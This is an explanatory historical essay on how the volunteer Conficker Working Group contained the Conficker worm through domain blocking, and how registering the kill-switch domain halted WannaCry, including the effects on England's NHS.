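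The other sinkholes raised a commercial problem, because a list of infected companies is useful to firms selling clean-up services and to criminals looking for targets. Members at first ran separate servers. In early February they agreed to put the data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which competed with none of them, and signed agreements about who could use it. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, members had secured every Conficker domain name for the next ten days. Microsoft also offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction, and the press paid more attention to the reward.

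### The appeal to more than 100 registries

Variant B++ appeared within about a week of the announcement and could receive updates without looking up a domain name. Variant C followed in early March with a much longer list of domain names, which Porras and colleagues thought might be a direct response to the blocking.

But the author had programmed variant C not to start looking up names until 1 April. Piscitello calls this "not very clever", because defenders then knew how long they had. SRI published its first analysis on 8 March, about three days after C started to spread, so the group had just over three weeks to prepare. If C had used its list from the first day, the author could have registered names under any of the 110 endings before most of those registries had heard of the problem.

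ICANN had never tried to contact all the national registries in an emergency. Its staff sent each one a list of names to block and explained why. Some contact details were out of date or led to people with no authority to act. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Others said they needed a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a day's delay matters when the list changes every day. But the lists depended only on the date, so the group could calculate them months ahead, and later did. A registry that needed a court order could in principle have asked for one covering the whole period.

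Blocking by list also affected names that people already owned. Variant C used shorter names than A and B, and Leder and Werner calculated that 150 to 200 of its names each day would match existing websites. The earlier variants also produced names already in use, including one for 13 March that belonged to Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected machines could have overloaded the site if the airline had not redirected the name to a sinkhole. Somebody had to check whether the owner of each such name was a real business, another researcher or the worm's author.

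The vast majority of registries joined in. The Rendon Group reports that on 1 April all the domain names were blocked and nothing happened. But it also found that a few registries considered the blocking illegal in their countries. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a single holdout would have left almost every machine infected with Conficker C within the worm author's reach. Piscitello more cautiously reports that the participants doubted every registry would act in time, and hoped that partial blocking would at least help them track the worm. The lack of an attack therefore shows that the worm's author did not use whatever gaps there were. Most of the group had expected this, because the author had little reason to strike while everybody was watching.

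### What got through

The volunteers' record on variants A and B was nearly perfect, but the Rendon Group's narrative says that they failed to register two domain names, on 10 and 17 March, and that more machines upgraded to variant C as a result. Elsewhere it says they missed three names in March. Porras and colleagues date the first upgrades to 5 March, before either miss, and believed that the upgrade file had come through names on the worm's list, which the volunteers had reportedly blocked. A miss on or just before 5 March would explain the third name, though neither source makes the connection.

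Nearly a million machines moved to variant C. This was a small part of the botnet, even though a single missed domain name could in theory have reached every machine with the variant that used it. There are several possible reasons why more machines did not move. A and B had separate lists of names, and SRI had no confirmed reports of A machines upgrading. Many computers would also have been off or behind a company firewall, and a registrar could take down a missed name once somebody noticed it. Still, a few clerical errors had moved several hundred thousand machines or more out of the group's reach. On 19 March, one member wrote to the others that they had lost the battle to stop A and B from becoming C.

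On 7 or 8 April the worm's author sent out variant E over the peer-to-peer network. It installed Waledac, a program for sending spam, and a fake antivirus product that tried to frighten people into paying for it. On 3 May variant E removed itself and left C in place, so it looks as though the author had rented the machines to another criminal group for a month. Elektor Magazine's *Abandoned Zombies Haunt the Net* says that the fake antivirus fooled nearly a million people, who paid $50 to $100 each, and that police in several countries made arrests in 2011. Nearly a million victims seems too many for Conficker alone, because variant C was on roughly a million machines and nearly every owner would have had to pay.

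The Rendon Group knew of no further updates after variant E. All but one of the people it interviewed thought the volunteer group had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. They were much more critical of the clean-up, which one of them called an "absolute failure". About a year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still had variant A or B. The volunteer group had concentrated on blocking in February and March and did not set up a clean-up team until after 1 April.

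It is unclear how much an earlier start would have achieved. Some members wished they had contacted internet providers systematically from the beginning, while another thought the task was impossible and the group should never have taken it on. Conficker stopped its victims from updating Windows and visiting security companies' websites. Many owners had pirated copies of Windows that they could not or did not want to update. People who saved their files to a USB stick before cleaning a computer often reinfected it afterwards. Cleaning up required action by millions of owners, most of whom did not know that anything was wrong, whereas blocking required the cooperation of about a hundred organisations.

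### The people who did the work

The evidence about how the group worked comes mostly from its own members. For its study, the Rendon Group interviewed 15 of them and let them comment on the draft, and core members helped write the recommendations. Two of the interviewees, Rick Wesson and David Dagon, had also helped get the study funded, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's papers. Because members were so involved in the study, its criticisms of the group are more convincing than its praise.

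Most of the early members knew each other already. One estimated that 80 to 90% of them had also fought other botnets. Because they had worked together before, they could share sensitive data without weeks of negotiation. But relying on existing contacts also left out useful people by accident. A researcher who joined more than a month late said "nobody invited us", and the members relied on SRI's first analysis of the worm, which was written by people who had not yet joined the group. By late March the main mailing list had at least 300 subscribers. Members worried that the worm's author might be one of them, and made their decisions on smaller lists.

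Many members had full-time jobs and did this work unpaid, at night and at weekends. Nobody could give orders, and one member said "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Most had expected to hold the botnet back only briefly, until owners patched their computers. When asked what advice they would give themselves a year earlier, members most often said to prepare for a longer effort. Several described burnout. They never started one technical task that would have taken at least six months, because they assumed the group would have dissolved by then.

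Registries and registrars took domain names away from their owners at the group's request, usually without involving a court or regulator. Often this was plainly justified, since a surprising number of the sites were spreading other malware. The Rendon Group found only a few cases in which the volunteers had shut down a legitimate site, and says that they restored those sites promptly. But this account comes from the people who requested the takedowns, and their records would not include an owner who did not know whom to complain to. Piscitello quotes an anonymous security expert who warned that people tolerate rule-breaking more readily the first time, and that a single mistake would attract much more attention the next time.

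The US government did little as an institution, though it paid for SRI's research and an FBI agent was at the Atlanta meeting. Police from several countries also followed the mailing lists. One interviewee exaggerated in describing the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team, joined the list only in mid-March, almost four months into the outbreak, and members complained that information flowed mostly in one direction. One member said that fighting malware was not really the government's job, while another said it sounded like exactly the sort of thing a government should do. Several thought that American leadership would have made cooperation with other countries harder. China's quick agreement gives this some support, though nobody can say how it would have answered a request from Washington.

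### Two or three paid staff

None of the 15 interviewees recommended a permanent organisation to manage all such threats. They argued that every threat is different, so a body designed for the last one would have the wrong members for the next. Containing Conficker required registries above all, whereas containing Slammer had required network operators who could filter traffic. The interviewees also valued competition between security companies, and thought that rivals had stayed in the group because it worked by consensus and nobody could overrule them. They preferred to maintain contacts and shared tools between emergencies and to form a new group for each one.

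The recommendations include a paid staff of two or three to keep track of tasks and priorities. Individual members suggested a project manager, some administrative support and one or two technicians, and nobody asked for more than five people. Volunteers would still have done most of the work.

These two positions are compatible, and the events of March support the second. The group missed names because of mistakes in preparing the lists, at a time when the volunteers were too busy to check them twice. Later, a database error let several more names through, but people double-checking the lists caught them at the last moment. An employee whose main job was comparing each day's list with the register would have had a good chance of catching the March errors too. Some interviewees thought mistakes would have happened anyway, which is probably true over several years. But for the cost of a few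 salaries, avoiding one mistake in March might have kept hundreds of thousands of machines from upgrading.

The objection to a standing body is weaker when several threats arise at once. The Rendon Group asked several members whether they could have handled two worms like Conficker at the same time. One thought they would have managed, and another said there was "no chance". A third believed this had already happened, because Zeus, a botnet that criminals used to make large profits, had grown while everyone was working on Conficker. Forming a new group for each threat works only if enough of the same experts are free. Piscitello similarly argued for formal structures alongside the voluntary ones.

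### How hard the author tried

The Rendon Group thinks the volunteers made things harder for Conficker's author, but also that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". The volunteers therefore may not deserve all the credit for preventing what Conficker could have done. Porras and colleagues warned that in the worst case it could disrupt "not just countries, but the Internet itself".

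Conficker's author was a skilled programmer who followed the defenders' work closely and often responded within weeks. Variant A relied on an outside website for a file that matched internet addresses to countries. Researchers cut off access to the file, which may have slowed the worm, but variant B carried its own copy. The updates stopped after April 2009, even though machines infected with variant C could still exchange files without using domain names. Some registries also later stopped blocking the domain names on C's list, which gave the author another way to reach those machines. Interviewees admitted that a determined author would eventually have found a mistake in the A and B lists.

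Nobody knows why the author stopped. The publicity and the reward may have made the botnet too risky to use or sell. If so, that was partly the group's achievement, though an unplanned one. Alternatively, the author may have been satisfied with the income from variant E or lost interest. Some people suspected that the whole botnet was a distraction or a test.

Conficker's author controlled around a million of the machines the group failed to protect, through the peer-to-peer network, and used them for about a month of spam and fraud. This is the best guide to what the group prevented. With several million more machines, the author would most likely have committed fraud on a larger scale. An attack on the internet itself was possible, but nothing the author did suggests such a plan.

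Without the group, a few companies would probably have kept registering domain names until their money ran out, as FireEye had done with Srizbi. Variant C would then have made the task hopeless. No other organisation was preparing to take over, so the worm's author would probably have regained control of most A and B machines by the spring of 2009. The group's work therefore greatly affected who controlled the botnet, but how much harm it prevented depended on the author's intentions, as it had with the Morris worm and Slammer.

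### What changed afterwards

The most concrete change after Conficker was ICANN's Expedited Registry Security Request process, which lets a registry facing an urgent threat ask for a temporary exemption from parts of its contract. Previously, this had depended on the right lawyers happening to be at the same conference. ICANN also began collecting a security contact for each national registry and proposed a response centre for the domain name system. Groups that formed to fight other malware copied the Conficker group's division into small teams.

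Nobody created the small paid staff as members had suggested it, but Shadowserver now does much of the continuous work. Shadowserver (2026) says it sinkholes hundreds of botnets and scans every older-style (IPv4) internet address many times a day. According to the Internet Society, it sends free daily reports to national response teams covering 175 countries and to more than 9,000 network owners. These reports address the weakest part of the Conficker effort by telling the people responsible for a network which of its machines are infected.

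Shadowserver's funding is more organised than the donations of early 2009, though still voluntary. Since October 2022 most of the money has come through the Shadowserver Alliance, a group of paying partners. Shadowserver's *Alliance & Funding Drive* (2025) says the organisation "survives on" partner fees, donations, grants and funded projects. The Internet Society gave it $400,000 in 2026 for core operations, including sinkholing. Response teams around the world use Shadowserver's service every day, but it still depends on sponsors renewing their support.

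Governments have also taken a larger part in some operations. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* describes one against Sality, another peer-to-peer botnet. The security company CrowdStrike worked with the US Department of Justice, the FBI and foreign police to redirect the botnet's traffic to a sinkhole, while Shadowserver helped internet providers and response teams find and notify victims. The Conficker group had no comparable way to interrupt variant C's peer-to-peer traffic.

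Conficker has declined slowly. Shadowserver counted about seven million infected systems in October 2009, although it warned that one address might not correspond to one infection. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, found nearly a million infected machines six years after the sinkholing began, long after the worm's author had abandoned them. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports that the security company Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections during 2017. The worm had not necessarily grown again, since a count over a whole year can include repeat infections of the same machine.

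Conficker was still spreading in 2026. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) describes factories and other industrial sites that installed monitoring for the first time and discovered infections many years old. Carhart and Hoff both work for Dragos, which sells help with such problems, but their explanation of why the infections last is plausible. The control computers may run Windows XP, and the owner may be able to stop them only once or twice a year. Current antivirus software does not support them, and a technician's laptop or USB stick can bring the worm back after a successful cleaning. In *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart says investigators often find 10 to 70 different worms at one site. Carhart and Hoff give no worldwide total for Conficker, and sinkholes cannot provide one because infected machines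 with no internet connection never contact them.

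## 12 May 2017: how registering one address stopped WannaCry

Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry by registering a single domain name, without knowing that this would stop anything. The name cost $10.69, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*. Containing Conficker, by contrast, had taken about a hundred registries and a new list of names every day. Keeping Hutchins's domain working over the next few days was much harder than buying it.

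### What the worm did

WannaCry got into computers through EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file sharing that came from the US National Security Agency. TechCentral reported that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained it along with other NSA tools and leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, so most owners had nearly two months to install it before the worm appeared on 12 May.

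According to Lee, Mercer and colleagues at Talos, Cisco's research group, a machine infected with WannaCry searched its local network and random internet addresses at the same time. When another machine accepted a file-sharing connection, the worm used EternalBlue to install DoublePulsar, a back door from the same leak, and loaded a copy of itself through it. Because of the local search, a single infection from outside could spread through a whole hospital or factory.

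A separate program encrypted the victim's documents, pictures and databases, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin. Paying did not get the files back, because the attackers did not monitor the payments or provide a decryption tool, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos.

Kryptos Logic, the Los Angeles security company that employed Hutchins, tested the exploit and found it unreliable (*WannaCry*, 2017). The worm infected a Windows 7 machine only after several attempts, and it stopped trying an address after five. It did not infect Windows XP machines over the network, though some of them crashed. Mackenzie found that more than 97% of detections came from Windows 7, although many people at the time blamed XP for the outbreak.

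### The check at the start

Each new copy of WannaCry began with a short test, before it spread or encrypted anything:

1. Contact one fixed web address, a meaningless string of 41 characters followed by .com.
2. If the address answers, exit.
3. If it does not answer, install the worm so that it starts again with Windows, attack other machines and encrypt the files.

Nobody had registered the name when the outbreak began, so there was no answer and the attack went ahead.

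The worm checked the address only when it started, so registering the address did not stop copies that were already running. Encrypted files stayed encrypted. A machine that was already attacking others continued until someone restarted it or until the worm stopped scanning after 24 hours. It could still break into an unpatched computer and start a copy there, but the new copy would get a response from the address and quit before infecting other computers.

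The unpatched computer also remained open to attack, and the next copy of the worm to infect it would contact the address again. This is consistent with Cisco's records, which show that requests for the address peaked nearly ten hours after the first request and about three hours after Hutchins registered it.

### Why anyone would build this in

Only the people who wrote WannaCry know what the check was for. One explanation is that they wanted a kill switch in case they lost control of the worm. Hutchins argued on his blog, MalwareTech, that it was a badly designed test of whether the worm was running on an analyst's machine.

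Analysts run malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer that often imitates the internet. Some sandboxes answer every request for a name, even an unregistered one. Malware that gets an answer for an unregistered name is therefore probably in a sandbox, and it can exit before the analyst sees what it does. The malware Necurs, for example, looks up five random names and exits if all five lead to the same IP address. WannaCry checked a single name written into its code. Once Hutchins had registered that name, every copy that could reach it exited as if it were in a sandbox.

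Mackenzie also thinks this explanation is likelier. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither explanation satisfactory. Writing for Virus Bulletin, a publication about malware, he points out that researchers routinely register any unregistered domain name they see malware contact. WannaCry's creators should therefore have expected someone to register this one very quickly, whichever purpose it served. They could have used more effective ways to detect a sandbox, or built an off switch that outsiders would have been much less likely to find.

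Grooten's objections show that the design was poor, but poor design is common, and it seems easier to explain if the code was a sandbox test than if it was an off switch. A programmer who had heard of the Necurs method and simplified it to one name would produce this code. Someone who wanted a personal off switch would presumably have wondered who else could use it. Lee and colleagues add that the name looks almost hand-typed, with most characters from the top two rows of letters on the keyboard, so it probably didn't get much thought.

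After Hutchins's arrest in August 2017 on charges unrelated to WannaCry, some people suggested that he had planted the check himself to become a hero. scrapbird's *On why MalwareTech was the first to find the WannaCry killswitch* shows that the address was hard to miss, and that finding it took no inside knowledge and little reverse engineering. The address appears as readable text in the program file, in the network traffic recorded from a single sandbox run, and in the program's main function. scrapbird had used a later sample by mistake, but the address is in the same place in the original.

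### The afternoon of 12 May

Cisco's name service received its first request for the address at 8:24 am UK time. Hutchins, who was 22 and worked from home in the UK, was supposed to be off that week. At around ten he checked a British platform for sharing cyber threat warnings, where he had been following a different piece of malware. He saw a few ordinary reports of ransomware and later went to lunch with a friend.

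When he got back at about 2:30, the platform was full of posts about ransomware hitting National Health Service systems all over the country. Ransomware in one public body would have been unremarkable, but so many cases at once suggested to him that the malware was spreading by some route other than email, since most staff don't open malicious messages.

Hutchins got a sample with help from a fellow researcher known as Kafeine. He ran it in his test environment, saw it look up an unregistered domain name, and registered the domain immediately, as he usually did.

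Salim Neino, the chief executive of Kryptos Logic, told the US Congress that the name was registered at about 10 a.m. Eastern time, or 3 p.m. in the UK. By then, WannaCry had been spreading for at least six and a half hours. Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, also says that the team found "what looked like an anti-detection mechanism" in the code before registering the name. In an account published the day after the outbreak, Hutchins says he did not yet know what the name was for when he registered it. His account fits later events better, because three hours later he was still trying to find out.

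A new domain registration takes a little while to take effect across the internet. While he waited, Hutchins ran the sample again. It encrypted his dummy files and then began connecting to random IP addresses on the port used for file sharing, which made him think of the leaked NSA exploit. He asked on Twitter whether anyone could confirm that the malware spread by itself.

Seconds after the domain went live, an analyst at Talos asked Hutchins for the sample and then couldn't get it to do anything. This was the first sign that the registration had disabled the worm. Hutchins found it curious but had no time to investigate, because his sinkhole servers were close to their limit. Most of the load came from a large botnet he had redirected to them the week before.

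At about 6:23 p.m. he asked Jamie Hankins, a colleague who also worked from home in the UK, to check whether the worm would later switch to other domain names, as Conficker had done every day. About five minutes later Hankins reported that registering the name had triggered the encryption. If Hankins was right, the registration had caused the worm to encrypt files on every computer it reached that afternoon.

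Hutchins contacted Kafeine, who sent him a tweet that Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint had just posted. Huss had found that the worm failed to run now that somebody had sinkholed the domain name.

Hutchins settled the matter by running the sample twice. The first time, the name worked and nothing happened. He then edited his test machine's hosts file, a local list that overrides name lookups, to make the connection fail. This time the worm encrypted everything, and he writes that he jumped around with excitement at having just been "ransomwared". He had changed only whether the connection succeeded, so the registration must have been what stopped the worm.

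TechCrunch interviewed both men in 2019 and reported a longer timeline. Hankins first wrote that he thought they could stop the worm, but doubts followed. He said they took 45 minutes to understand code that was "not complicated". It had one condition and two outcomes, but while he read it, the television news was covering closed emergency rooms, and at one point his fitness tracker showed an average of about 140 heartbeats a minute. The two timings can both be right if Hutchins's five minutes cover only the mistaken first answer.

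For part of that time, the people who had registered the domain did not know whether to keep it online. If they had believed the false alarm and taken it down, the worm would have started encrypting again. The worm had been harmless to new victims for more than three hours before they were sure.

### Keeping the address online

If the sinkhole failed, new copies of WannaCry would get no answer and carry out the attack, whereas an outage at an ordinary sinkhole only interrupts data collection. Neino appears to have fully understood this risk only late on the second day, when he asked Hankins whether machines would be infected if the sinkhole went down.

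At about eight on Saturday morning, somebody tried to take the address offline by flooding it with traffic from a Mirai botnet. Mirai is malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers. Months earlier, a Mirai botnet had knocked the network company Dyn offline, along with several well-known websites. Hutchins and Hankins had been tracking Mirai in public, and Hankins said that its operators "weren't fans of us". The sinkhole ran partly on rented Amazon servers, and the system automatically added more as traffic grew. Other floods followed over the weekend, and Kryptos Logic thanked the hosting company OVH for keeping up with one of them.

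The researchers also lost two of their servers, which law enforcement officers seized at a data centre in France amid confusion over whether the address was spreading WannaCry or preventing it. The mistake was easy to make because a server that every infected machine contacts looks just like a criminal's command server. In his post on the Saturday, Hutchins thanked the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for helping to prevent such misunderstandings, but its reassurance evidently did not reach everyone.

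Two people in their early twenties did most of this work. Hutchins stayed awake for more than 30 hours after the attack began. Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days and slept on his sofa with the laptop open, afraid at every alert that the address had gone offline. They also exported data so that the FBI, the NCSC and Shadowserver could notify victims. On Sunday, newspapers printed Hutchins's face on their front pages, and reporters waited outside his home.

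Several companies offered to take over the hosting. The two men were wary, partly because they thought some of the companies wanted publicity, and Hutchins worried that it would be harder to identify and warn victims if someone else ran the address. But he decided that carrying on was too great a personal risk. Two days after the outbreak, they approached Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from floods of traffic. Cloudflare took over the hosting just after midnight on 16 May, for free and without announcing it.

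Accounts differ on how badly they needed the help. Kryptos Logic wrote that it had several contingency plans and used outside resources only in the later stages, as the attack died down. Hankins told TechCrunch, "We couldn't have done it without them," and Cloudflare's Justin Paine said that Mirai was still attacking at full strength at the time of the transfer. A security company has reason to sound in control, so the two people who did the work probably give a more reliable account of how precarious the situation was.

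Still, by July 2019 the address had not gone down once. A month earlier, a routing failure that Cloudflare blamed on Verizon had cut off part of the internet for several hours. Hankins counted 220,000 attempts to run WannaCry during the failure and said the kill switch had not been affected. Cloudflare was still getting a handful of requests a year to take the address down, from people who believed it was spreading the worm.

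### What the figures count

Every copy of WannaCry that started up and reached the address left a record at the sinkhole. Most published figures come from these records.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First two days | About 100,000 | IP addresses that contacted the kill switch |
| First two days | About 1 million | Infections in which the ransomware did not run |
| First two weeks | About 727,000 | IP addresses of likely victims, after filtering |
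| First two weeks | 14 to 16 million | Estimated infections and reinfections averted |
| First month | Over 60 million | Infection attempts blocked |
| One day in December 2018 | 2.7 million | Contacts, from 220,648 IP addresses |
| June 2019 | About 60 million | "Detonations" of the ransomware prevented |

None of these figures measures how many computers were saved. A whole company can share one IP address, so counting IP addresses can miss most of its machines. Counting contacts inflates the total, because the same machine is counted again each time it restarts with the worm installed or a neighbouring machine attacks it again.

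One organisation that Kryptos Logic followed shows how uncertain the number of infected machines is. It had a single infection on 18 May and had produced close to 150,000 contacts by 25 May. Kryptos Logic guessed that at least 15,000 machines, and possibly as many as 150,000, were involved. Far fewer unpatched machines under constant attack could have produced the same total.

People also changed what the figures meant as they repeated them. In May, Kryptos Logic estimated 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections", a total that includes some machines many times. In June, Neino told Congress that the blocked attempts could have affected at least 10 to 15 million unique systems. The chairman's opening statement in the House Science Committee's *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2017) combines the two measures as "unique worldwide system infections and reinfections".

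Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm reached 2 to 3 million machines without harming them, in addition to a few hundred thousand that it disrupted before the registration. In 2026, Hutchins wrote on MalwareTech that the worm encrypted a couple of hundred thousand machines and reached between 3 and 16 million. The sinkhole data don't seem to allow a more exact estimate.

The attempts do show that many organisations did not know they were at risk. The largest attack that Neino had measured by mid-June 2017 hit a well-funded hospital on the US east coast on 8 and 9 June, four weeks after the outbreak. The sinkhole recorded about 275,000 attempts from the hospital over those two days, and Neino thought it very likely that the hospital still hadn't noticed. Because the ransomware was disabled, its staff had no visible sign that they needed to patch.

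### Blocked networks and edited copies

The kill switch protected only machines that could reach it. A computer on a network with no internet connection got no answer, so the worm still ran. Some companies and internet providers also removed the protection by blocking the address, which is usually a sensible way to treat an address that malware contacts. Kryptos Logic warned that they were unknowingly putting their systems at greater risk.

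Automated tools can still lead people to block the address by mistake. ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (February 2026) rated it "high risk, avoid" with 95% confidence because of its link to WannaCry. Any filter that acted on this rating would expose the network behind it. The security company Armis (2019) describes a deliberate attempt to block one network's route to the address so that the ransomware could spread to new devices.

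Other people soon edited the worm, and on Sunday 14 May a version appeared with two letters of the address changed. A researcher caught it on a decoy machine and sent it to Matthieu Suiche, another security researcher. Suiche found the new address in less than a minute, registered it at once and pointed it at the sinkhole that Hutchins and Hankins were running. He reports in *WannaCry* (msuiche, 2017) that this soon stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the new version.

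The next day Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had registered the address used by yet another version, and that the address was receiving one connection a second. Kryptos Logic thought that whoever made these versions wanted researchers to find the new kill switches, since removing the check would have been as easy as changing the address.

Registration could not stop every copy. eSecurity Planet's *WannaCry Ransomware Lives On Despite Kill Switch, Microsoft Patches* describes a version that checked a name ending in .test, which nobody can register. Another version, uploaded on 14 May to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, ignored the check. It could spread but could not encrypt anything, because the archive that held its encryption program was corrupt. Suiche expected the corruption to be a temporary mistake.

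It lasted much longer than that. Mackenzie studied 5.1 million attempts to infect Sophos customers in the last three months of 2018 and found 12,481 different versions of the worm's file. He obtained 2,725 of them, which accounted for nearly 98% of the attempts. All 2,725 bypassed the kill switch and had a corrupt archive. The most common was the file from 14 May, with 29% of detections. Someone had apparently made the changes by editing the finished program instead of rebuilding it from source code, so Mackenzie doubts that the worm's original creators were involved.

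The broken versions probably spread so widely because they did too little harm to be noticed. People clean or replace a computer when its files are encrypted, but an infection that only spreads to other computers can run for years. WannaCry also skips a machine that already has a copy, so the broken versions kept the working one out of many computers. Mackenzie compares the effect to a vaccine but doesn't recommend it, because a machine that can be infected has usually gone without patches for years and is vulnerable to far worse attacks. Some later versions did cause serious trouble. In August 2018, one forced TSMC, the largest contract maker of computer chips, to shut down some production lines.

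Mackenzie saw the original file only 40 times in those three months, yet in December 2018 the kill switch was receiving about 17 million contacts a week. The numbers differ partly because an original copy that reaches the address quits before attacking anyone, so Sophos would never see it.

The edits may explain some of the rest. About half of the samples had the address removed or altered. The others still contacted the original address but ignored the answer, so they would have appeared in the sinkhole's records even though they had no working payload. If so, the figure of 60 million detonations prevented in June 2019 includes many that could never have happened. Mackenzie took the figure as a sign that thousands of computers might still have the original worm. That could also be true, since a few thousand busy machines can make a great many contacts.

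The address still responded when ScanMalware tested it in February 2026. It ranked 722,284th among the names that Cisco's customers look up, which is high for a meaningless string, though some of those lookups come from researchers and scanning tools. In September 2026 Hutchins wrote that anyone who connects a new server to the internet and listens on the usual ports will still see attempts by WannaCry to infect it.

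## How much of WannaCry's containment was luck

WannaCry had disrupted much of England's National Health Service (NHS) by the time Hutchins registered the address. The harm there is unusually well documented, so the NHS is a good place to start in assessing how much his timing mattered.

The NHS in England consists of trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and community services, and thousands of general practitioners' (GP) practices. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, found in the April 2018 version of its *Investigation* that WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts. At 34 of these, it locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 did not report an infection, but many had switched systems off as a precaution or depended on an infected trust's records. The worm also infected 595 GP practices, about 8% of the total. An earlier version of the report,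 from October 2017, had listed 81 disrupted trusts, including 37 where staff were locked out. Four trusts then disputed their classification, according to *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), the official review by the NHS's chief information officer.

NHS England recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May. That count excluded follow-up outpatient visits, so officials used the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate more than 19,000 cancellations in all. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled, and five hospitals sent some emergency patients elsewhere. Trusts reported no cases of harm to patients.

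### Two estimates of the cost

People usually quote a figure of £92 million, from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018). Officials assumed the attack had disrupted 1% of a week's care, which they valued at £19 million. The other £73 million is for IT work, nearly all of it in the weeks after the attack. Nobody had collected data on this work, so officials assumed a level of support for each organisation based on its size and how badly the worm had disrupted it. They had only "a few anecdotal reports" of actual costs, so almost four fifths of the total is based on very little evidence.

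Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospital records to compare infected trusts with uninfected ones during the week of the attack, and that week with other weeks that spring. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day and cancelled many more outpatient appointments. The researchers valued the lost activity at £5.9 million (95% confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). They found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm.

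The £5.9 million figure is better supported than the £92 million one but covers much less. It leaves out GP surgeries and all repair work, which could be expensive. Barts Health, a large London trust, put its losses at about £4.8 million, including the cost of hiring experts.

### The official response

The Department of Health had a plan for a cyber attack but had not tested it with local organisations. Smart later told MPs that this was "purely timing", because a test was due and the worm came first. But NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had already sent alerts in March and April 2017 asking trusts to install Microsoft's patch. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts, none of which passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

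| Time on 12 May | Event |
|---|---|
| Late morning | The first trusts report problems |
| About 1 pm | Four trusts have reported ransomware, and NHS Digital alerts the Department of Health |
| About 3 pm | Hutchins registers the address |
| 4 pm | Sixteen trusts have reported attacks, and NHS England declares a major incident |
| 4:55 pm | NHS Digital sends a technical description and advice across the NHS |
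| 6:45 pm | NHS England takes charge of the response |

Both official reports say that a researcher activated the switch in the evening, which is when the researchers became sure that it had worked. But Neino puts the registration at about 3 pm, before the NHS response rather than after it. On that timing, NHS England declared a major incident about an hour after the worm had become harmless to any new machine that could reach the address, and NHS Digital sent out its advice almost an hour later.

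For most of the afternoon it was unclear who was in charge. Some trusts reported the attack to NHS England, others to NHS Digital or the local police. Many could not use email because the worm had disabled it or they had shut it down themselves. Staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. This was not an official channel, but the National Audit Office heard that it had worked well. According to Smart, several national bodies separately asked hospitals for the same information. NHS England's IT team had no on-call rota, and its staff came in voluntarily.

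Without central advice, trusts protected themselves as they thought best, and some disconnected from the national NHS network. This was reasonable given what they knew, but at a trust already infected, disconnecting could have cut machines off from the kill switch. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, advised organisations to make sure their computers could reach the kill switch's address directly, and to set up an internal substitute if they couldn't.

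The emergency procedures worked much better for looking after patients. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 kept treating emergency patients throughout the weekend, and by Tuesday only two hospitals were still diverting them. NHS Digital sent 54 staff to help hospitals on site. Sir Chris Wormald, the department's most senior official, told the MPs who examine government spending that the emergency plan "basically worked" (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). The committee's chair replied that it had worked "with a bit of luck because the kill switch came in". The chair's version fits the timings better, because the official response helped hospitals cope and recover but began too late to contain the worm.

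### What the switch changed for the NHS

After the attack, NHS bodies identified 21 more trusts whose machines had contacted the address but had not locked anyone out. The worm may have reached these trusts after the registration, or staff may have been checking their connection to the address. Smart told the Public Accounts Committee that some of the contacts were such checks. He was reluctant to give any figure, but suggested 21 organisations as the worst case if nobody had found the switch so quickly.

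Without the kill switch, the worm would probably have infected more than these 21 additional trusts. By the time it reached them, new copies could no longer spread from most of the machines they landed on. Otherwise, each newly infected computer would have attacked others in its own trust and across the NHS network. The worm would also have encrypted more machines at the 34 trusts it had already hit.

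Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in the north or in the Midlands and east of England. NHS England believes that the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, and that their security was no worse than elsewhere. If so, many trusts in London and the south escaped because the kill switch was working before the worm reached them. The pattern could also be chance, if the first trusts infected happened to share connections with their neighbours.

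Rob Shaw of NHS Digital told the committee that more than two thirds of trusts had patched, which would mean that WannaCry could have locked out at most 78, a little over twice as many as it did. The true limit was probably higher. Smart found that over half of local NHS organisations had left systems unpatched when patches were due, because they worried about how the downtime would affect patients, and a trust that had patched most of its computers may have missed some.

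Ghafur and colleagues calculated that if WannaCry had hit every trust as hard as the infected ones, the lost hospital activity would have been worth £35 million. The estimate assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of trusts infected, which seems optimistic, because the five hospitals that turned emergency patients away in May could send them to neighbours that were still working.

#### The Friday

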